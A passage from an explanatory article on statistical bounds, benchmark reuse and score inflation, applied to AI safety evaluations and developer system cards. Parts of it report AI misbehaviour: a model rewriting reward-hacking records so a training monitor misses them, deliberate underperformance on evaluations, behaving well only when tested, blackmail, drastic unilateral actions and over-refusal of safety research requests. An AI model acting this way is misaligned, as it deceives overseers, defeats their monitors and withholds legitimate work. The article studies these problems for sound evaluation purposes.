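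These results concern how well a model predicts text, not how often it responds unsafely, and a non-vacuous bound can still be weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead bases its measure of complexity on the number of internal features a model uses. For Google's Gemma-2B, it guaranteed a loss of at most 13.60 bits, compared with a measured loss of 6.43 and 17.97 for random guessing. For the smaller GPT-2, the bound was worse than random guessing unless the calibration sample was large.

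Bounds for fine-tuned models are closer to what a safety tester needs. The base model can be part of the decoder, so only the change made in fine-tuning needs to be described. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this approach to five models of up to 8 billion parameters that classify responses as safe or unsafe. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of extra weights, gave vacuous bounds in every case. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled examples, describing the LoRA updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits.

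Lamb and colleagues therefore trained as little as one number per layer and stored it in two bits. For one 8-billion-parameter judge with 32 layers, the numbers took 64 bits, but the scaling factors needed to read them took another 512. Sharing a single factor across all layers cut the total from 576 bits to 80. The upper bounds on the judges' error rates on BeaverTails were between 16.9% and 22.6%, and the judges were between 2.1 and 6.7 points less accurate than with LoRA. Lamb and colleagues also obtained non-vacuous bounds from only 792 examples. They computed all these bounds from the judges' training data, without any held-out data.

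Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used similar compression on a model with 4 billion parameters, trained by trial and error on tasks such as mathematics and programming. They first trained a teacher model with no limit on description length, then trained a student to imitate it using only a tiny update. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. The search for a good model can therefore use a large capacity, because the bound's complexity penalty counts only the length of the final description. But the guarantee covers only the student, and the datasets were large, with between 440,000 and 2.5 million tasks. Zhu and colleagues also note that nobody has shown that much larger models can stay accurate after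 this much compression.

Even 80 bits is a lot for a small benchmark. A developer who tuned an 80-bit update on the 500 refusal prompts and saw no failures could claim only that the failure rate is below 11%.

### Describing the recipe instead of the weights

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, observe that another team can reproduce a result by running the training recipe from a new random starting point, without the original weights. They therefore define the description length as the number of bits an expert would need to reproduce the result.

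The length of an instruction depends on what the expert reading it already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was created and has been asleep since. In their ImageNet example, the instruction "train with momentum 0.9" can be that short because the technique is older than the test set. Batch normalisation is newer, and it may have become popular partly because it did well on ImageNet, so a referee who knew the name would already have information about the test set. The researchers must therefore explain batch normalisation in full and count every bit of the explanation.

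"Rip van Winkle's Razor" gives a written recipe for ResNet-152, an image classifier with a measured error of 4.49% on 50,000 ImageNet images. The recipe's estimated length is 426 bits if each character of English counts as one bit and the imaginary referee who reads it knows the methods of AlexNet, an earlier network that may have been developed independently of the test set. This length gives an upper bound of 7.39% on the true error. With a less generous count and a referee who doesn't know AlexNet, the recipe takes 1,032 bits and the bound is 9.49%. Both bounds are useful, and both hold however many networks other teams had tested on ImageNet. However, they rely on a person's estimate of what the referee would understand, and they depend on the size of the test set. With 500 prompts and no failures, a 426-bit recipe would give a bound of 45%.

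### Fresh agents as referees

An AI agent can play the referee in an experiment, because a new copy has no memory of earlier runs. Bertran and colleagues had one agent, the explorer, improve a model over many rounds while seeing the model's score on a validation set. A second agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a short prompt. A third, the reproducer, received this prompt and the training data, but no validation data, no code and no record of the search. All three were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The eight datasets covered tables, images, text and human preferences between chatbot answers.

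The researchers tried to reproduce 41 new best scores that the explorers had set. With prompts of 64 or 32 tokens (words or fragments of words), the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, in 38 cases at each length. One language-modelling strategy with about 30 non-standard choices could be reproduced from 16 tokens but not from 8. On the six datasets where the researchers tried an empty prompt, the reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts contained real information.

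The formal guarantee is weaker than these results may suggest. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the margin is about 20 points for 5,000 validation examples and 62 points for 500. Bertran and colleagues say this count is loose because the agents write in a technical shorthand that uses few of the possible strings, but they leave a sharper count to future work. The bound also applies only to the reproducer's model. A close match is evidence that the explorer's strategy was simple, but it doesn't give a confidence interval for the explorer's model. A developer who wanted the guarantee would have to release the reproducer's model instead.

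In a second experiment, they limited what the explorer could see. After each attempt it learned only whether the new model had beaten the best so far, a variant of Blum and Hardt's Ladder. The limits, set in advance, were 50 attempts and seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the model at the $j$th improvement depends only on which of the other 49 attempts were the remaining $j-1$ improvements. There are

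$$N_j=\binom{49}{j-1}$$

possibilities, which is 1 for the first improvement and about 14 million for the seventh. With 5,000 validation examples and the 5% chance of error divided equally among the seven improvements, Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 2.4 points for the first and 4.7 points for the seventh. Bounds based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification datasets, some of which had more examples. The actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

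These margins do apply to the explorer's own models. Explorers under the restriction did as well as those that saw exact scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. On the 500-prompt refusal benchmark, the same procedure would give an upper bound of 4.2% for a seventh improvement with no failures, compared with 92% after 200 rounds of exact scores.

The researchers also checked whether compression fails when explorers overfit. They used runs in which explorers had the validation data and overfitted at 38 of 102 checkpoints, mostly through what amounted to training on the validation examples. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. As a test for overfitting, the method therefore had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

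That is a good result against blatant cheating, but this method catches blatant cheating most easily, because a reproducer without the validation examples can't train on them. It provides little evidence about slow drift, where each revision gains a fraction of a point by luck. This drift could stay below the 5% threshold and still matter a great deal for a failure rate near zero.

### When the decoder has already seen the benchmark

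Every bound in this family requires the decoder to be independent of the test set. The decoder includes everything that turns the description into a model, such as the base model, the training data, and any agent or referee who reads the description. If the decoder contains information about the benchmark, a short description can be enough to retrieve a great deal of it.

Suppose the recipe is "Refuse only the prompts in AdvBench." At one bit per character, this is 36 bits long. With 500 AdvBench prompts and no failures, the formula gives an upper bound of 5.4% on the failure rate. But a decoder that has memorised AdvBench can follow the recipe exactly and produce a model that fails on practically every new request. If the decoder had never seen AdvBench, the developer would have to include the text of the prompts in the description.

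The decoder may contain information about harmful requests in general. As Lamb and colleagues explain, the base model has to be independent of the particular sample, but not of the distribution the sample comes from. A model trained on other examples of people asking for weapons instructions can therefore serve as the decoder, and that training makes short descriptions possible. A system prompt is also part of the decoder and adds nothing to the description length if the developers wrote it before seeing the sample, but they must add its length if they chose it using the sample. Lamb and colleagues are not aware that their benchmarks were in the base models' training data, but the benchmarks are public, so independence remains an assumption.

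Independence is even more doubtful for the research agents. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might have memorised parts of the validation sets. They argue against this by noting that the explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and that reproducers did worse when the prompts became very short. Both findings are evidence that the agents couldn't recall a winning strategy from the start, but not that they lacked partial knowledge. An agent that has read years of papers on CIFAR-10 knows which methods scored well on its test images, so its choices may depend on those images.

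They also cite the small gaps between validation and held-out results. But for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both sets came from the same public pool of test images. An agent that had learned from the whole pool would do too well on both sets, so the gap would stay small. One of the tabular datasets is better evidence, because the researchers generated it themselves and no pretrained model could have seen it. The reproducers matched the explorer at all four checkpoints on that dataset, with both 32 and 64 tokens.

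The simpler guarantees also fail if the pretraining data included the benchmark. If all 200 snapshots descend from a base model trained on the 500 prompts, a different set of published prompts would have produced a different base model and 200 different snapshots. The list of snapshots then depends on the test set before the developer has scored anything, so neither the 9.5-point margin for the list nor the 6.1-point margin for a single snapshot applies.

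## How much inflation has test-set reuse caused in practice?

The bounds for adaptive selection cover the worst case, in which developers use every score in the most harmful way. When people reuse large test sets in ordinary ways, measured inflation has usually been small, often below one percentage point. In automated searches that score candidates on a few hundred examples, it has averaged about three points. Most of these studies measure accuracy, so an inflated score here is one that is too high.

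### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The obvious way to measure inflation is to test old models on new data, but a model may do worse on new data simply because the new data are harder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, faced this problem when they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, which researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures and drew on the same sources, collecting 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. If $\hat R$ and $R$ are a model's measured and true error rates on the old data, and $\hat R'$ and $R'$ are those on the new data, then

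$$\hat R'-\hat R=\underbrace{(R-\hat R)}_{\text{inflation}}+\underbrace{(R'-R)}_{\text{change in the data}}+\underbrace{(\hat R'-R')}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error can't explain these drops, because with 10,000 images it is at most about one point at 95% confidence. For a single model, we can't tell from the data how much of the drop comes from inflation and how much from a change in the images.

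Recht and colleagues therefore looked at the trend across models. Each point gained on the old images went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet, and the order of the models hardly changed. If researchers had fitted the old test set more closely each year, later models' scores would have been more inflated, and gains would have been smaller on the new images than on the old ones.

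Their preferred explanation is that the new images are slightly harder. The original ImageNet researchers kept an image only if enough paid online workers agreed that it matched its label. Recht and colleagues tried three ways of choosing new images from one pool, all with correct labels. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original to 2.1 points above it, depending on how readily workers had accepted the images.

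*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the ImageNet accuracy drop to a winner's curse in image selection. Recht's team had tried to match the rebuilt set to the original on the share of workers who accepted each image, but they estimated that share from only about ten workers per image. A high estimate was more likely to be due to chance for an unfiltered image than for one that had already passed ImageNet's filter. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

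Test-set reuse may have caused some of that remainder. The trend across models doesn't rule this out, because raising every score by the same amount would leave the trend unchanged. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their argument and suggest that closing it would probably require a truly random sample from the original distribution, not a second round of data collection.

### Kaggle's hidden scores

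Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, holds back samples of this kind, usually by splitting each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winner. Both parts come from the same distribution, so the difference between a model's two scores reflects inflation and chance, not a change in the data.

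*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 were scored by plain accuracy. Apart from five outliers, these 34 had average differences within about two points of zero that were as likely to be negative as positive, as chance would produce.

People use the best submissions, and an average over all submissions is a poor guide to them, so Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top tenth by public score. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, this group's public scores were about one point above its private scores in one competition, about one point below in another, and close to them in the other two. Differences too large to be explained by chance were more common in the top tenth than among teams' first attempts. Some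 overfitting therefore seems likely, but the effect was small even after as many as 35,000 submissions.

The study by Roelofs and colleagues is less reassuring for a benchmark of 500 prompts. Of its five outliers, one had a split that was not properly random, and the other four had very little test data. One of those four had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. The researchers don't count these outliers as overfitting, since small samples give noisy scores anyway. That is fair, but it means that their conclusion rests on large test sets. They suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

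### Tuning on the test set deliberately

Kaggle entrants also had a reason to avoid overfitting, since only the private score could win them a prize. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of choosing a model by its test score. They trained 36,000 models, using eight network designs on each of five benchmarks.

For each design, Fregonara and colleagues made 30 runs, each with a new random split into training, validation and test data. In each run they trained 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. They then compared the test accuracy of the model that had the best validation accuracy with that of the model that had the best test accuracy. If the validation and test sets are the same size, both selection rules pick equally good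 models on average, but only the second rule's score benefits from luck on the test set. The average gap between the two scores therefore estimates the inflation.

The table gives results for three of the benchmarks. MNIST-1D is a small artificial task derived from handwritten digits, and MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Run-to-run noise is the standard deviation of the validation-tuned models' test accuracy across the 30 runs.

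| Benchmark | Runs in which both rules chose the same configuration | Average gap, by design | Run-to-run noise, by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 97 of 240 (40%) | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 1.8 to 2.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 114 of 240 (48%) | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0.21 to 0.29 points |
| MRPC | 28 of 240 (12%) | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 1.2 to 1.4 points |

When one configuration is clearly the best, it tends to score highest on both sets, in which case tuning on the test set gains nothing. This was common on the image benchmarks, and the small number of configurations tried doesn't fully explain it. When Fregonara and colleagues repeated the experiment for one MNIST-1D design with 100 configurations and larger test sets, the two rules still agreed in 16 of 30 runs.

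The average gap was smaller than the run-to-run noise in 20 of the 24 combinations of design and benchmark. All four exceptions were on MRPC, which has much less data than CIFAR-10. The ranking of the eight designs stayed the same on MNIST-1D and CIFAR-10, and on MRPC only two adjacent designs swapped places.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers may tune on the test set if they say so openly. The evidence supports this for comparing designs that were all tuned in the same way. But run-to-run noise is the wrong standard for judging inflation in a claimed failure rate, because noise can move a score in either direction, while selection on the test set can only make the result look better. An average gap of 1.6 points would be unacceptable to a developer who wanted to claim a failure rate of 1%.

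The experiment was also a mild test because random search is non-adaptive, meaning it does not learn from earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues note that adaptive methods might produce larger gaps, and that inflation can build up as many groups reuse one test set for years.

### Automated search on small validation sets

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared random search with Bayesian optimisation on 64 datasets, mostly tables of data. Bayesian optimisation does learn from earlier scores. It uses them to predict which settings will score well, and tries those next. Each search tried 250 combinations of algorithm and settings, and they repeated each search 100 times. For datasets with more than 3,000 examples, they used 500 for validation, which is also the number of prompts in the refusal benchmark.

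Validation accuracy overstated the accuracy of Bayesian optimisation's final choice by an average of 3.3 points on the 29 datasets with two classes and 2.9 points on the 19 with more classes. The median was 2.3 points in both groups. On the census dataset Adult, the inflation was 2.2 points, well within what selection alone could cause. For 250 equally good candidates with a true accuracy of 85%, the formula $s\sqrt{2\ln k}$ limits the selection bias on 500 examples to about 5.3 points.

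To separate adaptive overfitting from luck in selection, Schröder and colleagues examined every configuration the search proposed, not just the winner. Under random search, a proposal's validation score is right on average, however late it comes. Under Bayesian optimisation, scores became more inflated as the search went on, and the last proposals on the Adult dataset scored about 0.8 points too high on average. The trend was statistically significant on 25 of 29 binary classification datasets and 16 of 19 multiclass datasets, but on only 3 of 16 regression datasets.

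The adaptive effect persisted with more data. On the Adult dataset, with 100 validation examples, the models that Bayesian optimisation selected had 1.1 times as much inflation as those from random search. With 5,000 examples, they had 3.3 times as much. Larger samples reduced the luck in random search faster than they reduced the effect of adaptation. Bayesian optimisation still found models that did better on new data, even though their validation scores were too high.

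Inflated scores also sometimes lead to bad choices. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed searches from seven earlier studies, keeping the runs in which tuning had at some point really improved on the first configuration. In about 60% of these runs, the final choice was as good on test data as any earlier leader in the search. In about 10%, it was worse than the first configuration.

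AI agents that do machine-learning research face the same problem. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment on MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions for agents. Picking each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the agents' medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap overstates the harm from misleading validation scores, because a submission picked by its test score also benefits from luck on the test set.

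### Fresh questions for language models

For language models, the effects of reuse are hard to separate from those of *contamination*, where the training data included the test questions. Both make the model depend on the test set, so either may cause a drop in scores on new questions.

The clearest replication is GSM1k, a set of new school arithmetic problems that imitates the popular benchmark GSM8K. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems word for word, which suggests that these models had memorised some of the problems.

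A replication of this kind has to show that the new questions are no harder than the old ones. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) checks this for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The researchers used their new questions to measure score inflation in 20 models only after the questions had passed four tests of whether they could be told apart from the originals.

Several later studies reword existing questions instead of writing new ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing changed models' accuracy but largely preserved their ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on 3,691 questions and their paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Paraphrasing did sharply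 move models that the researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. But a paraphrase is not a new draw from the distribution, so a model chosen because it happened to know the answers to these particular questions will probably still know them after rewording.

Evidence from 2026 conflicts on whether contamination is getting worse. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs. After its correction for contaminated tasks, the discrepancy in success rates was 42.5% for models from 2023 but only 5.2% for those from 2025. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found that some recent base models could reproduce complete test questions and answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking, though this may overcorrect,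 since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway.

Hardt gives a reason to expect less stable rankings for language models than for image classifiers. Language model developers train on different and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so a weaker model can outrank a stronger one if its training data happened to include more material like the test.

### Models that make the same mistakes

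Researchers have proposed several reasons why inflation is usually far below the worst case. Bertran and colleagues argue that successful strategies may be short enough to describe in a few words. Researchers may also respond only to clear improvements, or models may resemble one another.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If two models are each wrong on 24.4% of images, 85% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.59 between their errors. By the earlier formula for related snapshots, this correlation reduces the limit on selection bias by about 36%.

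Mania and colleagues also used the similarity to tighten the union bound. Let $D_j$ be the amount by which the score of model $j$ understates its true error rate, and take model 1 as a reference. For any $t\ge0$,

$$P\Big(\max_j D_j\ge\varepsilon\Big)\le P(D_1\ge\varepsilon-t)+\sum_{j\ge2}P\big(D_j\ge\varepsilon\ \text{and}\ D_1<\varepsilon-t\big).$$

If some model's score is off by $\varepsilon$, then either the reference model's score is off by nearly as much, or the two models' errors differ by more than $t$. When two models agree on most images, their errors rarely differ by much, so each term in the sum is small.

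For the 50,000 ImageNet test images, the ordinary bound covers 257,397 models with a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence. With pairwise agreement of at least 85%, the new bound covers about four times as many. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models, this is equivalent to narrowing the margin by only about 4% for a fixed number of models. Assuming that models make independent mistakes on a set of hard images and none elsewhere would allow about $10^8$ models, but this stronger assumption holds only roughly for ImageNet.

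In the adaptive case, the bound assumes that all the models that could have arisen are similar. If a small enough set of reference models resembles all the others, the square of the margin grows like $\sqrt k$ over $k$ rounds instead of like $k$. Even then, the constants are too large for a small benchmark. The margin for 200 rounds of exact scores on 500 prompts is 86 points.

Agreement also has to be judged against the failure rate. Two models that each fail on 2% of prompts agree on at least 96% of them, even if they never fail on the same one. High agreement between safe-looking models is therefore weak evidence that they fail on the same prompts.

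### More possible answers

A different explanation, from Feldman and colleagues, is that a test's scores reveal less about its correct answers when each item has many possible answers. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer if there are only two, but rules out just one of the 1,000 in ImageNet. The scores of random guesses also vary less when there are more possible answers, so a high score reveals less about any single item.

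Feldman and colleagues proved that after $k$ scores on $n$ items with $m$ equally likely answers, the inflation is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln n}{nm}},$$

as long as $k$ is below about $n/m$. The majority-vote attack on two answers achieves $\sqrt{k/n}$, so apart from the logarithm, an attacker needs a number of scores that grows at least in proportion to $m$ to achieve the same inflation.

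They also attacked ImageNet, starting from a classifier that was right about 75% of the time. Their best attack considered only the classifier's two most likely answers for each image, so the task had nearly the form of a two-answer test. With 5,000 scores, it inflated accuracy by about 3 points. The majority-vote attack would gain about 7 points from the same number of scores on 50,000 two-answer items with no prior knowledge.

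The number of classes can't be the whole explanation. In Schröder and colleagues' study, adaptive overfitting was weaker on datasets with more than two classes, but total inflation was only slightly lower. Roelofs and colleagues also examined 40 competitions scored by AUC, a measure normally used for two-class problems, and found results broadly similar to those in the other competitions.

### Preserved rankings and absolute rates

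These studies most consistently find that better scores usually identify better models. This supports using a benchmark to choose between snapshots, but a safety claim depends on the failure rate itself, and every measured rate can be wrong even when the ranking is right. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of automatically generated benchmarks, makes the same point and therefore checks scores separately from rankings.

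In the study by Recht and colleagues, the best CIFAR-10 model still ranked first on the new images, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. They attribute the increase to harder images, not reuse. Either way, someone who relied on the old rate would have expected only about a third of the errors that occurred.

Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set raised all the designs' scores by nearly the same amount. The rebuilt test sets could not rule out this kind of inflation, which leaves rankings intact. Schneider and colleagues say that the absolute value of the validation error doesn't matter for tuning, because its main use is to rank configurations.

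The same shift can be serious for a safety claim. Suppose ten snapshots have true failure rates of 2%, 3% and so on up to 11%, and reuse lowers every measured failure rate by 1.5 percentage points. The ranking is still correct, so the developer releases the best snapshot, but reports its failure rate as 0.5% instead of 2%. In a million requests of the same kind, the developer would expect 5,000 unsafe responses and get about 20,000.

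## Do the reassuring findings carry over to safety evaluations?

Most of the studies that found little inflation measured accuracy on thousands of test items. A refusal benchmark may have only a few hundred prompts, and a developer who reads the prompts a model failed can write training examples aimed at them. That raises a score more directly than adjusting a learning rate does. Inflation may still be limited, because a failure rate near zero has little room to fall and developers want their models to be safe in use as well as on the test.

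The published evidence doesn't show how large the inflation is. Models often do worse on new safety prompts than on old ones, in one case by 57 points, but the new prompts in these comparisons were also of a different kind and probably harder.

### Snapshots in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, gives results for the final snapshot with its safeguards on, unless it specifies otherwise. For catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training and bases its decision on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and found no meaningful differences from earlier cards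 in its introductory section on training.

Reporting the final snapshot prevents a developer from quoting scores from different snapshots on different tests. But the right margin depends on why that snapshot was the final one. If training ended on a schedule that no test result could change, the margin for a single model applies. If earlier scores affected the training data or the stopping point, the selection was adaptive and the margin is wider.

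Test results can also influence the next model. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported problems in some areas of child safety. It had largely dealt with them by changing the instructions given to the model on claude.ai, and was working to address them in training for future releases. Developers should act on bad results in this way, but if they then test the successor on the same prompts, those prompts have already influenced the model, even if nobody trained on them.

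### What Anthropic keeps out of training

Anthropic described these precautions more fully in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The report uses "Goodharting" to mean that a model learns to do well on an evaluation in a narrow way that doesn't reflect its behaviour elsewhere. Training on the evaluation is one cause. The report adds that frequent iteration against an evaluation could have a similar effect if developers have many ways to adjust the model, which is the problem of feedback histories.

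To keep public test sets out of the training data, Anthropic filters for canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find stray copies. It also built no copies or near-copies of its alignment evaluations for training. When it finds a problem, it uses a three-part division modelled on training, validation and test sets:

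1. The outer layer consists of monitoring during training, audits of the model's behaviour and monitoring after deployment. Anthropic does not train against this layer or use it to refine a fix.
2. When the outer layer reveals a problem, the team builds a simple fixed test that recreates it, and tries out fixes against that test.
3. The training data for the fix come from a third distribution, different from both.

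For example, the model was refusing too many requests about AI safety research. The team traced this to an imbalance between existing datasets and corrected it without training on any requests about safety research. A fix for blackmail by AI agents took several months and used data very unlike the evaluation. The team chose not to fix some problems, such as models reporting their users' wrongdoing to outsiders, because it had not studied the causes well enough.

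This division should prevent a model from memorising the tests. But the outer layer is not strictly a held-out set, because its findings determine which problems the team fixes. By the swap test, a different audit finding could have led to a different model. This dependence is probably weak if each audit generates new scenarios and stronger if it repeats old ones. Anthropic judges the risk of Goodharting for Mythos Preview to be low, based on the precautions rather than on a measured difference between scores on used and unused tests.

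### Testing until the model passes

Critics of the system card for Claude 4, which Anthropic published in May 2025, argued that its methods could not reliably prevent the release of a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended). As they understood the process, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots, used the results to guide training, and released a snapshot once enough tests passed. Any model released this way will have passed most of the tests, whether it is safe or not. The value of a pass therefore depends on how often an unsafe model would also pass.

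An unsafe model could pass by luck, which is an example of the winner's curse. The released snapshot might only be the first to pass this set of tests, and might fail similar tests as often as the other snapshots do. A model could also have learned to behave well only in the tested situations, or it could recognise tests and behave well only during them. The critics pointed out that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, but did not test the released version. Anthropic believed that the released version would have done better, but a developer who had trained until its own tests passed would believe that whether or not it was true.

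Researchers who worked on the assessment replied that this was not a good description of their process. They had relied mostly on adaptive search, in which people and automated tools look for inputs that make the model misbehave, and much less on fixed sets of prompts. This was how they found the model's tendency to take drastic action on its own initiative, and they never built a test set for it. For blackmail, they made only general efforts to improve the model's character, because they didn't understand the cause and considered training on similar scenarios too narrow a fix. One of them also thought the team had not iterated very hard against the assessment. They stressed that the assessment was not a safety case, meaning a full argument that the model was safe to release.

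Adaptive search avoids part of the problem. The searchers choose inputs after the model exists, so those inputs can't have shaped it. Because they look for failures, their inputs will usually cause failures at a higher rate than ordinary use does. But an unsuccessful search doesn't give an upper bound on the true risk, because the inputs aren't random draws from any distribution. The researcher who made this reply also conceded that the same problem recurs with the search methods. A team could keep revising the model until its best search methods stopped finding failures, and the model might then be safe only against those methods.

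The same researcher accepted that the critics' description was accurate for some mundane behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Refusal benchmarks measure this behaviour, so the developer with 200 snapshots and 500 prompts can take little reassurance from the reply. Another team member said the team had not kept any test completely aside until the end, but had given less weight to tests that had strongly influenced training.

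Feedback histories are hard to reconstruct from memory, as the exchange shows. The first researcher originally wrote that the team had not tried to reduce the model's drastic actions, then withdrew this and said there had been some sort of mitigation, probably with little effect. Applying a bound that counts feedback histories therefore requires a record made at the time.

### Choosing with a test or training against it

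Choosing a model by its test results can have a very different effect from training on them, not just a weaker one, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that has the goals its developers intended, but only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

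If the developer trained 1,000 models from randomly chosen ideas, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Now suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. Suppose also that, for any misaligned model that fails, a small change to the weights would make it pass without making it aligned. Training will then probably find that change. Nearly every model will pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned will stay close to 10%. This argument depends on the path that training takes, so it isn't a theorem.

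If the developer instead keeps the test out of training, throws away each model that fails and starts again with another random idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many attempts it took. Each attempt fails with probability 0.82, so

$$P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{first pass on attempt }t)=\frac{0.82^{\,t-1}\times0.09}{0.82^{\,t-1}\times0.18}=\frac12.$$

The earlier failures appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. On average the developer needs between five and six attempts.

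This is consistent with the earlier calculation for a team that retries until a model passes, where allowing 200 attempts raised the upper bound from 0.6% to 1.6%. The 50% figure uses a known share of good candidates, while the bound has to hold whatever that share is. Suppose one candidate in ten fails on 0.1% of requests and the rest fail on 1%. The safer type passes all 500 prompts 61% of the time and the other type 0.66% of the time, so a model that passes is the safer type with probability 91%, assuming the candidates' results are independent. But if every candidate fails on 1% of requests, a model passes only by luck, and 200 attempts will probably produce a pass.

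### When retries do harm

The calculation assumes that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. A common objection is that the ideas are likely to succeed or fail together, because the same community of researchers produced them and they may all rest on the same mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, but each failure is now evidence that none of the ideas work. The table shows the chance that the first model to pass is aligned.

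| Attempt on which a model first passes | Independent ideas | Ideas that may all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 38% |
| 10 | 50% | 21% |
| 20 | 50% | 4% |

In the second case, a developer who reports a pass without saying how many attempts failed first leaves out most of what a reader needs. If the developer keeps trying until something passes, the result has a 35% chance of being aligned, averaged over the possible numbers of attempts.

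A weak test also gives little protection even if the ideas are independent. If only 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Retries are also harmless only if the developer picks the next idea without using the test results. In practice, developers study a failure and use it to choose the next attempt, which is somewhere between random retries and training on the test. For accuracy, the measured harm from doing this was modest in the automated searches that Schröder and colleagues studied.

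Anthropic reports a safety experiment in which repeated attempts with feedback had a much larger effect. In reward hacking, a model gets a high reward without properly doing its task. Anthropic took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably detected and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that the monitor would be less likely to notice. With one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough for it to count as a severe problem. When Mythos Preview could try up to ten rounds of five variants and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically adversarial because the company doesn't train against the monitor. The second setting also allowed up to 50 attempts instead of one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of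 the difference came from the feedback.

The test's accuracy must also stay the same across candidates. Accuracy measured on older models may not hold for newer ones. In adversarial trials of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. A test that catches 90% of weaker models may catch fewer models with this ability.

### The case for training on the test

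A published response to the argument for keeping the test out of training points out that this doesn't always produce the best model. By Bayes' rule,

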